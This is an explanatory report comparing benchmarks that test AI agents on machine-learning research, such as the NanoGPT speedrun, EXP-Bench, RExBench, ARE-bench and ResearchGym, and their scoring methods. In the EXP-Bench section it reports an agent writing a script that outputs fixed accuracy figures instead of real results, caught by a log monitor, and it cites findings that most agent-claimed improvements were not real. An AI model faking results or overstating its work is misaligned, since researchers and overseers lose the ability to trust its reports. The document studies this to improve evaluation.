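Much higher figures come from a different track of the competition, which counts training steps instead of time and restricts changes mainly to the optimizer, the schedules and the starting weights. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on this track without internet access for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026). The agents started from a script that needs 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 81.7% of the 690-step gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, Opus 4.8 39.4% and GPT-5.5 8.1%.

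The 81.7% is calculated the same way as FSR, but the tests differ too much to make it comparable to o3-mini's 46%. Prime Intellect's gap covers a whole series of human improvements, its agents had no hints, and a method that needs fewer steps may take longer per step. Prime Intellect's test handles noise more strictly. A claim counts only if the average loss over eight runs with fixed random seeds is below 3.27859, slightly under the target, so that a claim would pass by luck alone about once in a thousand tries.

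Its ranking of models is less certain than its scores. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, for 8.7 days with Fable 5 and 2.9 days with Opus 5. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was at 3,010 steps and Opus 5 at 3,045. Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps at that point, so the 35-step gap doesn't show which model is better.

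Most of the models had similar ideas, all close to published methods. The better agents experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline results with several seeds, retested rejected ideas after the script had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. This care matters because an agent that can't tell a gain from noise will keep building on changes that do nothing. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji et al., 2026) compared agents' claims with their logs on three benchmarks, including a training-speed record, and found that only 16–29% of the claimed improvements were real.

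### Records made with AI systems

AI systems have also set official records. By April 2026, METR's history listed four that credit an AI system together with a human. All four systems were purpose-built for research or optimization:

- Hiverge improved the way the GPUs share work, along with some connections inside the network (record 32).
- Locus merged several operations of the loss calculation into one (record 60).
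- Aster made the code use GPU memory more efficiently (record 69).
- Station changed the learning rate and trained on short sequences first (record 72).

*Aster* (2026) reports three of these gains: 1.3% for Hiverge, 0.9% for Locus, and 1.6% for Aster, which cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations. Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, later found an improvement of similar size in METR's test. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 had reached 2,930 steps on the optimizer track in May, against a human baseline of 2,990.

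METR rated the ideas behind the four records as shallow to moderate, and all applied or adapted existing techniques. But a random sample of recent human records would look much the same, so four cases can't show that AI systems have shallower ideas. Station also found that the compiled code ignored one of the script's settings, a bug that human contestants had missed for months. It is unclear how much of this the systems did alone, because the record history doesn't show how closely people directed them or how many earlier attempts failed.

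## Grading a complete experiment step by step

In the NanoGPT speedrun, the organisers have already chosen the data and the number to improve. EXP-Bench, by Kon and colleagues, leaves more of the experiment's design to the agent and grades that design along with the code and the conclusion. Its 461 tasks come from 51 papers and contain 12,737 separately gradable parts, about 28 per task.

### From a paper to a task

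The papers appeared in 2024 at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Kon and colleagues looked for papers with public code, many citations and a popular repository, and turned them into tasks with a partly automated pipeline:

1. A language model reads the paper, including its tables and figures, and extracts a research question, an outline of the method and the expected outcome. It then searches the whole paper again, because details of the setup may be in an appendix.
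2. An agent searches the repository for the chain of scripts that produces this outcome.
3. The pipeline runs the scripts in a clean container and compares the output with the paper. If the run fails, the agent corrects its choice of scripts and tries again.
4. The agent traces the working scripts and lists the steps that an implementation needs. This list becomes part of the marking scheme.
5. A person checks the task against the paper. The pipeline then hides the files that would give the answer away, such as the README and the original scripts.

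When the agent found no matching scripts, people checked the task by hand. Early versions of the pipeline produced some flawed tasks. One question gave away its answer by asking whether a forecasting method could achieve "around 34.64% lower MACs" (a count of arithmetic operations) than a rival. Another task required the agent to use a script that the pipeline had hidden.

Kon and colleagues fixed problems like these as they found them. Checking a paper took a person two hours at the start and only about 20 minutes by the end, and the language models cost about $60 per paper. But an EXP-Bench paper yields nine tasks on average, so the reviewer had about two minutes for each. SciReplicate-Bench took far more expert time per paper.

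### A task about misplaced vehicles

One task comes from a paper on HEAL, a system that lets several vehicles combine their sensor data to detect objects. Combining the data requires knowing where each vehicle is and which way it faces. The research question is whether HEAL still detects objects well when this information is slightly wrong.

The agent receives the question, an outline of the method and the repository without the script that ran the original experiment. Following the outline, the agent must add random noise to each vehicle's position and heading, measure detection at several noise levels, and compare HEAL with systems without protection against such errors. Further instructions list the noise levels (0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres or degrees) and the accuracy measures.

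The marking scheme has a part for each stage of the experiment:

- **Design.** The dataset and HEAL's architecture stay constant. The noise and the way of combining the data vary, and the experiment measures detection accuracy.
- **Implementation.** There are 14 steps, from reading the command-line options to saving the results.
- **Conclusion.** HEAL should keep its state-of-the-art accuracy despite the noise, thanks to three named features of its design.

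An agent could guess this conclusion without running anything. The outline lists the same three features and includes an instruction to discuss how they contribute to HEAL's robustness, which implies that HEAL is robust. The experiment also can't show that those features are the cause, because it doesn't remove them one at a time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an evaluation script with much the same structure as the original. But it also wrote a second script that created result files with fixed accuracy figures for each noise level, regardless of what the evaluation produced.

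### The monitor, the judge and the validator

Grading begins with a language model monitor, which checks the agent's logs to see whether the agent opened the paper, used Git to switch to another version of the repository (which might still contain the hidden files), or used fake or placeholder data instead of running the experiment. In the HEAL attempt, the monitor found no sign that Claude had read the paper or switched versions, but it found the fixed accuracy figures, and the attempt failed.

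An LLM judge then compares the agent's work with the reference answer and gives three scores:

- D is the share of the design criteria that the agent met.
- I is the share of the implementation steps that it carried out.
- C measures whether the conclusion is correct.

Finally, a validator runs the agent's code in a clean container. Its score, E, is meant to show whether the code runs and produces the expected outputs, but a mock implementation can pass.

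Even people can be too generous when they read code. In a second published example, the agent had to train a small network to recognise the spoken words "yes" and "no". The task required three convolutional layers, which look for patterns across neighbouring moments of sound, followed by a linear layer. Kon and colleagues write that Amazon's Nova Pro built the model correctly. But the code they print has only a single linear layer, labelled a placeholder in a comment, and it takes 40 input values instead of the 23 the task specifies.

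Another weakness is that the same models had several roles. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the tasks, judged the answers and came first among the models tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which found the reference scripts, came second. A judge may give higher scores to answers phrased like its own, and the results don't rule this out. Regrading the same answers with an unrelated judge would show how much this affects the scores.

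### What the agents of 2025 scored

Kon and colleagues tested seven combinations of scaffold and model. The table shows four of them, with scores in percent. The IterativeAgent scaffold is designed to discourage agents from stopping early.

| Scaffold and model | D | I | C | E | D, I and C all correct | All correct, and the code runs | Tasks the validator ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, o3-mini | 18.4 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 420 |
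| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0 | 35.0 | 13.4 | 33.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 235 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 237 |
| IterativeAgent, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.4 | 20.6 | 2.2 | 25.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 111 |

The 0.5% for o3-mini amounts to two tasks, one on causality and one on generative models. The 0.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a single task in reinforcement learning. Kon and colleagues rank o3-mini first on this measure, but a difference of one task is too small to establish which agent is better. Claude did much better at producing correct implementations that run, scoring 14.9% against o3-mini's 2.9%.

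The columns also have different denominators, because the validator ran only some of the tasks. In reinforcement learning, Claude got everything right on 2.0% of tasks, but the figure is 3.0% when the code must also run. The second test is stricter, so its percentage couldn't be higher if both covered the same tasks. Both figures are consistent with one success, out of about 51 tasks in the first case and out of the 33 that the validator ran in the second.

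Claude 3.5 Haiku's results show how much grades from reading an agent's work can differ from grades from running its code. It scored higher on design and conclusions in OpenHands, but more of its code ran in IterativeAgent. This is probably partly because agents in OpenHands often stopped early without running the experiment.

In the conclusions, 26% of the errors were missing content, 20% were wrong interpretations, and only 3% were wrong numbers. In the implementations, 40% of the errors were missing essential components, and crashes often came from problems with the software environment. A language model sorted the errors into categories, and Kon and colleagues note that some of these may overlap.

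All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier. There are no known EXP-Bench scores for 2026 models, though someone may have measured them.

### How the score falls as checks are added

Kon and colleagues also calculated the average over all agents as each requirement is added. It falls from 20.6% with the monitor's check alone to 3.7% when the design and conclusion must also be correct, to 0.4% when the implementation must be correct too, and to 0.2% when the code must also run.

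The fall is steep, but the individual steps are harder to interpret because the order of the checks affects how many attempts each one removes. The last check, running the code, removes only half of what is left, which makes it look less important than reading the code. If the validator had come first, it would have removed most of the attempts, since no agent in the table has an E above about a third. The starting figure is also puzzling. Kon and colleagues say they calculated these averages only for attempts that the validator ran, and that it skipped attempts that had failed the monitor, so nearly all of the remaining attempts should pass the monitor's check, not 20.6%.

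### Partial marks and conjunctive scores

An invented task shows what earns points under each of the two kinds of score. Suppose the question is whether training an image classifier on rotated photographs helps it recognise other rotated photographs, and the correct answer is yes. The marking scheme has four design criteria and five implementation steps: load the data, make the rotated copies, train a classifier with them, train one without them, and test both.

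Anna's agent plans the experiment well but skips the training run without rotated pictures and the comparison between the two runs. Its code runs, and it guesses that the answer is yes. Ben's agent does the whole experiment correctly but doesn't list one library that its code needs, so the code crashes in the clean container. Carla's agent makes no mistakes.

| Agent | D | I | C | E | Average | Conjunctive score |
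|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 4/4 | 3/5 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 0 |
| Ben's | 4/4 | 5/5 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| Carla's | 4/4 | 5/5 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The average puts Anna's agent ahead of Ben's, although Anna's has no evidence for its answer and Ben's needs one more line in a list of libraries. The conjunctive score corrects this but gives both agents zero, so a developer who saw only that score wouldn't know that Ben's agent was nearly finished.

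On the few EXP-Bench tasks about probabilistic methods, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 86% for both design and implementation, and all the code that the validator ran worked. But none of its conclusions were correct, so it got no task entirely right.

### Whether an agent should have to pass everything

The main argument for a conjunctive score is that the parts of an experiment depend on each other, so one bad mistake can make the rest worthless. It also protects against a lenient judge. If an answer has three separate flaws and the judge has an independent 20% chance of overlooking each one, the judge will miss all three only 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

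Kon and colleagues add that scores are more stable when they require several parts to be correct at once. Their separate scores for conclusions and for running code varied a lot, while combinations such as "conclusion and design both correct" varied much less. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a score close to zero has little room to vary. If an agent passes a test with probability p, the standard deviation of a single result is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.40 when p is 20% and 0.07 when p is 0.5%. Relative to the average score, though, the standard deviation grows from 2 times the average to 14 times. A benchmark on which the best agents pass only one or two tasks is therefore a poor tool for ranking them, even if its scores look steady.

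Requiring every item to pass protects against lenient judges, but it also compounds the errors of harsh ones. The average EXP-Bench task has 28 items. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of correct items and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts all 28 items of a perfect answer is 0.97²⁸, or about 43%. At an error rate of 1%, the chance is about 75%. Real errors probably cluster on a few confusing items, which would make the loss smaller, but a perfect agent would probably still score below 100%.

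Some work differs from the paper but is just as good. The original HEAL script raises the position noise and the heading noise together, which gives four settings. Claude's evaluation script covers all 16 combinations, which is more thorough and fits the instructions equally well. One of the 14 required steps is to save pictures of the detections periodically. An agent that skips this step can still answer the research question, but it loses the mark for the step and therefore fails the whole task. About 8% of the design errors are "irrelevant" additions, some of which may have been sensible extra comparisons.

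These objections are strongest when an agent must meet every criterion on the list to pass. A benchmark can instead require only the conditions without which the result would be worthless, such as a fair comparison and real data, and give partial marks for the rest. The FrontierPhysics formula works this way. EXP-Bench at least publishes the partial scores beside the all-or-nothing score, so a reader can see where an agent fell short.

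### Checking only the final numbers

A benchmark can avoid many of these disputes by checking the agent's results and ignoring how it worked. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee et al., 2025) does this with 12 extensions of published research. The agent receives a paper, its code and a description of a new experiment that builds on the paper.

One task extends WinoDict, a test of whether language models can learn an invented word from a definition in the prompt. The agent has to replace the invented words with existing English ones, both common and rare, because a word's usual meaning might interfere with the new one. It must change the program that generates the test data and put each word into the right grammatical form.

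For every task in Edwards and colleagues' benchmark, an expert first wrote a solution and recorded its results. The agent submits its changes to the code, and the benchmark runs them on the same kind of machine with the same packages. If the experiment always gives the same output, the agent's results must match the expert's exactly. Otherwise, the researchers run the expert's solution five times with different random seeds, and the agent succeeds if its result is within two standard deviations of the mean.

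Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed, a correct solution with a new seed would fall outside the range about one time in seven. Edwards and colleagues reduce this risk by fixing the seeds wherever they can, and they report that no correct solution failed and no incorrect one passed.

This approach needs no LLM judge and accepts any implementation that gives the right numbers. It also makes guessing difficult. Edwards and colleagues criticise Curie, an earlier benchmark by Kon's group, for very general questions that an agent can often answer without running an experiment. Contamination is also less of a concern, because the solutions have never been public. The experts kept them off GitHub entirely, in case even private repositories there end up in training data. The papers behind EXP-Bench, by contrast, were public before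 anyone built the tasks.

The drawback is that the expert has already designed the experiment. The instructions have to be specific enough to produce one set of numbers, down to which library to use for computing a correlation.

The best of the 12 agents, Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands, succeeded in about 33% of its attempts. With hints written by people, the best result was still below 44%. Edwards and colleagues updated the study in April 2026, but the newest model it tests is GPT-5, so these results are also out of date.

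### Picking up someone else's unfinished project

EXP-Bench and RExBench both start from a published repository, which is usually tidier than a project in progress. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead draws 75 tasks from researchers' own sessions with AI agents. Each task starts in the middle of a session, with the researcher's files restored as they were at that point, including failed attempts and outdated versions. A workspace has 41 files on average.

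The agent has to carry out the researcher's next request, such as repairing a training script or adding a table to a paper. It also receives a summary of earlier requests that still apply, about ten per task. These may specify a method that isn't repeated in the new request.

An LLM judge grades the result against a checklist of about 16 items. The items describe outcomes so that any valid solution can pass. Lin and colleagues also drew items from what the researcher said later in the session, since complaints often reveal unwritten requirements. They kept such an item only if a competent researcher could have worked it out at the time of the request. Before using a checklist, they tested the judge on an empty answer, which should score near zero, and on a made-up answer that looked complete, which should score clearly below real attempts. Each task's author then reviewed every item that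 an agent had failed.

Lin and colleagues report a strict score and a partial one:

strict score = (number of tasks with every item passed) / N

partial score = (1/N) Σ (items passed in task c / items in task c),

where N is the number of tasks and the sum runs over all of them. They ran seven models three times on each task and published the results in November 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, with a strict score of 66.2% and a partial score of 92.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 got 56.9% and 90.2%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39.6% and 89.3%. The strict scores of all seven models span 40 points, but the partial scores span only 13.

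In 62% of its failed attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol missed just one or two items. Its mistakes were also concentrated in certain attempts. If it had failed items at random, with a 92.7% chance of passing each, it would have completed only about 31% of the tasks, but it completed about two thirds. Concentrated mistakes are better for a researcher than evenly spread ones because more of the work needs no correction, but the researcher still has to find out which attempts contain them.

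### Code that runs but changes the method

Two attempts at one ARE-bench task show why getting a program to run again isn't enough. The agent had to repair the training of a model that matches images to three-dimensional scans. In both attempts, training resumed and the model's parameters changed as they should. One attempt passed all 20 items. The other passed 16, because the agent had changed the coordinates, the labels and both loss functions the paper specified, so the program trained a different model from the one in the paper.

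Lin and colleagues often found such errors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 each scored about 69% when the checklist covered only explicit instructions and general professional standards. When it also included requirements from earlier requests and existing files, their scores fell to 40%, 32% and 28%, respectively. Some of that drop was inevitable because a longer list is harder to pass in full, but the added items also revealed a difference between models that had scored almost the same on the shorter list.

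The models did worst at designing experiments and carrying them out, passing all the relevant items in 59% and 57% of cases on average. They did so in 71% of cases for writing code and 86% for preparing data and software. In one failed design, GLM-5.3 Flash planned to record the cost of each method but set no rule for giving the methods equal computing budgets, so the comparison would have been unfair.

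ARE-bench depends on an LLM judge more than EXP-Bench does, because no separate program reruns the agent's work. To test how much the choice of judge matters, Lin and colleagues had two other models grade the same answers. The two models agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 items, but in 91% of their disagreements, DeepSeek's model failed an item that Qwen's passed. A strict score magnifies such a difference, and the ranking of models varied slightly more between judges on the strict score than on the partial one. There is still no independent human grading to check either judge against.

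GPT-6.1 Sol's lead may be partly due to its scaffold. It ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while the other models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Why the three scores don't form a trend

The best results are 0.5% on EXP-Bench, 33% on RExBench and 66.2% on ARE-bench, the newest of the three. These scores don't show progress from one benchmark to the next, because the tasks differ. EXP-Bench gives an agent 40 minutes to design, run and interpret an experiment with key files hidden. In RExBench, an expert has already designed the experiment. An ARE-bench task is a single step in a project. The agent gets a written summary of the earlier work and has to deliver two or three files or other results.

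The models are also newer, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of the difference is due to them. Running one 2026 agent on all three benchmarks would separate the two effects. Even for a single model, the score depends heavily on the benchmark. Lin and colleagues cite a 93% score for Qwen3.8-Max on a version of PaperBench, a test of replicating papers, that grades the code without running it. On ARE-bench, the same model passed every item in 37.8% of its attempts.

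## Grading research ideas by carrying them out

EXP-Bench, RExBench and ARE-bench tell the agent what to investigate. An agent that did research alone would also need to come up with ideas. Graders usually judge ideas by reading them, as the LLM judges in MLR-Bench do, because carrying out a single idea can take months. But a reader has to guess whether the idea will work, and there is good evidence that even experts are bad at predicting this.

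### Forty-three researchers and other people's ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that were not their own. The ideas came from the team's earlier study, in which experts had rated proposals from human researchers and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All concerned new ways to prompt language models, on seven topics such as factuality, coding and social bias, and each was meant to take no more than three months.

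Participants named their preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They could change the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project, then handed in their code and a paper of at least four pages. Each project received four or five reviews from a pool of 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from.

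The table compares these reviews with the ratings that the same ideas had received as proposals, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Extra fall for AI ideas | p-value of the extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
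| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures when reviewers judged them as proposals. They scored lower on all four as finished projects, but none of those differences is significant when each idea counts once. Si and colleagues also ran a test that treats each of the 181 reviews as a separate observation, and in that test the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. That test overstates the evidence, because four reviews of the same project are still evidence about only one idea. The study therefore doesn't establish that the human ideas turned out better.

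It does show that the AI ideas' scores fell further. Comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes much of the variation between ideas, so 43 projects are enough to detect the difference. On effectiveness, the AI ideas fell 1.83 points further, going from 1.17 points ahead to 0.66 behind. Most of that extra fall was the loss of a lead they held only as written proposals.

Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, which is a more worrying result for anyone who wants to grade ideas by reading them. Among the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the proposals that reviewers found most exciting tended to become the less exciting projects.

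### What else could have lowered the scores

The researchers made an average of 2.9 changes to each human idea and 3.1 to each AI idea, mostly to datasets, models, metrics and prompts. In six ideas, all from AI, they replaced human evaluation of the results with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of these, on prompting models to play roles from different cultures, had impressed a reviewer because native speakers would analyse the output. After the change, another reviewer complained that nobody had checked the output by hand. But when Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas.

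The researchers also spent less time on AI ideas than on human ideas, 94 hours compared with 113. They may have cared less about the AI ideas, or those ideas may have been simpler. A large difference in care seems unlikely, because reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally on code quality and on how faithfully they followed the proposals.

A finished paper also gives reviewers more to criticise than a proposal does. Reviewers of the papers commented on missing baselines, weak metrics and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had mostly overlooked. This may explain why even the human ideas lost 0.63 points on the overall score. It can't easily explain the rest of the drop in the AI ideas' scores, because the human ideas went through the same change of format and kept their scores on the other three measures.

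The fall in novelty scores is odd, since running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new. Perhaps reviewers could see more easily from the full papers how much a method resembled earlier work, or perhaps disappointing results lowered their opinion of everything else.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a newer model's ideas might hold up better when carried out. The weak correlation is less likely to be out of date, because it also depends on how well human experts predict results. But the study covers only prompting methods, which take few resources to test, and reviewers may be better or worse at judging other kinds of research.

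### Handing the experiments to a program

The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of expert work, far too much for a benchmark that people want to run on every new model. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system in which language models do this work instead. It takes an idea in plain English and returns a score:

1. A language model reads the idea and the baseline code and writes ten versions of the necessary changes. If a version doesn't fit into the existing code, the model sees the error and can revise it twice. The system keeps the first version that fits.
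2. A scheduler works out what hardware the experiment needs and waits for free GPUs.
3. A worker runs the experiment and uploads the results. If the code crashes, the idea gets no result.

The team used the system on two problems. The pre-training problem adapts the NanoGPT speedrun. Each idea gets 25 minutes of training and is judged by its final loss, with lower being better. The post-training problem starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model by comparing several of its answers to the same maths question. An idea's score is the highest validation accuracy the model reaches within a fixed time.

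Each language model first proposed 50 ideas and implemented them itself. On the pre-training problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 got valid results for about 90% or more of their ideas. On the post-training problem, Sonnet got valid results for 84%. When GPT-5 implemented the same ideas from Sonnet, the rates dropped to 78% for pre-training and 42% for post-training. Half of the post-training ideas that had produced a result now counted as failures.

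A completed run may also have tested something other than the idea. In the human study, reviewers rated how closely each project followed its proposal, but the completion rate does not account for this.

### Searching with the results as feedback

Si, Yang and colleagues then let the models learn from their results through evolutionary search, which repeatedly builds new candidates from earlier successes. The ideas in the first round are all new. In the second, half combine strengths of earlier ideas that beat the baseline, and the other half must differ from those the model has already tried. The share of combined ideas grows in later rounds. A full search produces 500 ideas for the post-training problem, in rounds of 50, and 800 for the pre-training problem, in rounds of 80.

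| Problem | Baseline | Best idea from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training (time to reach the speedrun's target loss) | 35.9 min | 19.7 min | 2.1 min |

The best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem as an assignment reached the human accuracy of 68.8%. The search's 0.6-point lead is weak evidence that it did better, because its 69.4% is the highest of 500 scores on the same validation questions that guided the search. On pre-training, the search nearly halved the training time but was still about nine times slower than the human speedrun record of December 2025.

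The feedback helped. With GPT-5, three rounds of search clearly beat the best of 240 independent ideas. But only Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on. Sonnet 4.5 reached its 69.4% in the third round by removing two parts of GRPO and tuning the settings, and it never improved on that score.

### Why the average rose and the best idea didn't improve

The team also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to make it more likely to produce ideas like those that earned high rewards. They trained Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model than those in the search. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on post-training, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on pre-training. The score of the best idea in each round fluctuated without clearly improving.

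The reward explains much of this. On the pre-training problem, an idea earns 1 divided by its final loss, or 0 if the code fails. The baseline has a loss of 3.255, so an idea that leaves it unchanged earns 0.307. The best idea from the evolutionary search reached a loss of 3.141, which would earn 0.318, only about 4% more. An ambitious idea that good would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to match the expected reward of a safe idea that always runs and leaves the loss unchanged.

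The average can rise without any idea getting better. If every idea that ran only matched the baseline, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of the ideas ran, and 0.246 would mean that 80% did.

The model's behaviour during training fits this explanation. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas in a round made one of two simple changes, either swapping the method that rescales values inside the network or averaging the network's weights over training. By the end, 119 of 128 did. The model's chains of thought also got shorter, probably because ideas with long ones failed more often.

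A research group usually cares more about its best idea than its average one, and the type of idea with the worse average can produce the best result. In the pre-training search, GPT-5's ideas for new algorithms had an average loss of 3.894, much worse than the 3.254 for its ideas for tuning settings. But the best algorithmic idea reached 3.170, better than the 3.195 of the best tuning idea. Training a model to improve its average here would teach it to avoid algorithmic ideas, including the kind that gave the best result.

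Si, Yang and colleagues briefly tried penalising ideas that resembled each other and rewarding longer reasoning, but saw no clear gain. Rewarding only improvements over the baseline would remove the advantage of safe ideas, but it would leave the model with few successes to learn from.

### Hiding a solution that people have already found

A benchmark that grades an agent's own ideas needs a standard for a good enough result. One way to set one is to choose a problem that people have already solved, hide their solution from the agent and compare the agent's result with theirs.

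*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) grades research ideas by carrying them out in seven machine-learning research competitions. The best agent tested, an experimental Gemini model from December 2024 in the MLAB scaffold, closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry.

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model judge how innovative the agents' methods were, and its judgments did not match the methods' measured performance. The judge may still have been right about innovation, since a method can be new and useless. But judging a method's innovation can't replace running it in a benchmark.

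*ResearchGym* gives agents the code repositories of five conference papers from 2025, with each paper's own method removed and the baselines left in. Its developers started with 1,387 highly rated papers, narrowed them to 90 with a language model and simple filters, and picked the final five by hand. When they put the missing methods back, they got close to the published scores, so the tasks are solvable as packaged. The five tasks have 39 sub-tasks, most of which test a method on another dataset or in another setting. Agents could search the web, but only for material from before October 2024, and the developers blocked 160 addresses related to the papers.

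An agent with GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 worth of model use per attempt. It beat the strongest baseline on the main sub-task in 1 of the 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average.

The one success also surpassed the published solution overall, but on only one of the paper's two measures. The task was to explain which parts of a time series had led a model to its prediction. The agent scored 0.589 on one measure, far above the paper's 0.463, but 0.525 on the other, below both the paper's 0.602 and the baseline's 0.573. The agent is 7% ahead overall only because ResearchGym averages the ratios of the agent's scores to the paper's.

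### Whether the idea or the implementation failed

An agent can fall short because it has poor ideas or because it can't make good ones work. To find out which, ResearchGym gave the agent a short description of the hidden method, without code or settings. On two tasks, the agent implemented the method but still scored below the baselines. On a third, about reinforcement learning, its plan described the method correctly, but the code meant to generate extra training data never produced any. The agent's final score was 71, compared with 4,102 in the original paper.

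*ResearchGym* concludes that implementation was the bigger obstacle. That seems right, but the ideas mattered too. On a task involving materials science text, the agent reached 83% of the published score with the hint and at most 49% without it.

Its own ideas also had little variety. In more than 20 attempts at a task on continual learning, where a model has to learn new things without forgetting old ones, the agents gave their methods different names but always trained a small set of added weights and penalised changes to weights that earlier tasks had relied on. The repeated attempts therefore explored fewer ideas than their number suggests. This resembles the narrowing in the reinforcement learning experiment, except that here nobody had trained the model on the task's rewards.

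Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex had twice as much time and money per attempt and ran into similar problems. Both are 2025 models, so the results are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

### Starting without any code

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) hides the published method and also removes the starter code. Its 20 tasks come from 17 papers and range from answering questions to predicting the properties of molecules. The agent receives a description, the data and 24 hours on one GPU. It must write code that trains a model, then submit predictions for a test set, without knowing the test answers or the score the paper reached.

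The tasks use different metrics, so Lupidi and colleagues convert each result to a normalised score:

normalised score = (φ(s) − φ(s_min)) / (φ(s_pub) − φ(s_min)), with φ(x) = −log₁₀ |x − x_opt|.

Here s is the agent's result, s_min is the worst result any agent got on the task, s_pub is the published result, and x_opt is the best possible value, such as 100% accuracy. The worst run gets 0 and a run that equals the published result gets 1. Because of the logarithm, going from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%, since both remove nine tenths of the errors. Runs that fail to produce a valid answer get 0.

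The best of 14 agents averaged 0.402. It combined OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a scaffold that searches through a tree of solutions. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.400 with the same scaffold but only 0.077 with a single try, so most of its score depended on the search. On four of the 20 tasks, at least one run beat the published result.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a newer system from some of the same researchers, raised that to six. It used Gemini 3 models and a scaffold in which several agents work in parallel. Its main experiments ran on eight GPUs, while the original agents had one, so the two extra tasks may be due as much to hardware as to better ideas. The benchmark was still in use in August 2026, when *AI Research Preference Models* based its experiments on it.

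In one of the original four successes, the agent had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The published solution trained one language model, RoBERTa, and reached 90.5% accuracy. The agent trained two larger models and a third, very simple one to combine their answers, and reached 93.1%, removing over a quarter of the errors. Lupidi and colleagues call this an original solution, but data-science competitors have combined models in this way for years, and the idea adds nothing to our knowledge of language. The earlier researchers might have got a similar gain if they had focused on raising the score.

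### One result on three scales

MLRC-Bench, ResearchGym and AIRS-Bench each compare agents with people, but their scales have different zero points, so the same result can look excellent or terrible depending on the benchmark.

In ResearchGym's continual-learning task, the GPT-5 agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the strongest baseline and 88.0% for the published method. The table shows the agent's and the baseline's scores on each scale, with the published method as the best human result. The AIRS-Bench scores are based on the assumption that the worst run of any agent scored 30%.

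| Scale | What scores 0 | Agent (80.4%) | Baseline (86.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed, as in MLRC-Bench | The baseline | −5.0 | 0 |
| Ratio to the published score, as in ResearchGym | An accuracy of 0% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Normalised score, as in AIRS-Bench | The worst run of any agent | 0.72 | 0.94 |

The agent did worse than the code it started with, but its score of 0.91 makes it look nearly as good as the researchers. The share of the gap closed makes the poor result obvious, but it exaggerates small differences when the baseline is close to the best result, just as the FSR does when a speedrun record is small.

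One weakness of the AIRS-Bench scale is that its zero point depends on which agents were tested. If the weakest agents had been left out and the worst run had scored 70%, the same 80.4% would convert to 0.47 instead of 0.72. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both use the same worst results. Counting the tasks on which an agent beats the published result avoids this problem, but it ignores how close the agent came on the others.

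### When a good idea gets a bad score

All of these benchmarks reward ideas that improve a metric within hours. In the pre-training problem, a method that helps only in long training runs would score poorly after 25 minutes, while a trick that speeds up only the first few minutes would score well. Si, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their best ideas may not work on larger models or other data. Testing the top-scoring ideas on a model several times larger would catch some of those that don't hold up, but it would still miss ideas that scored poorly because their benefits come late.

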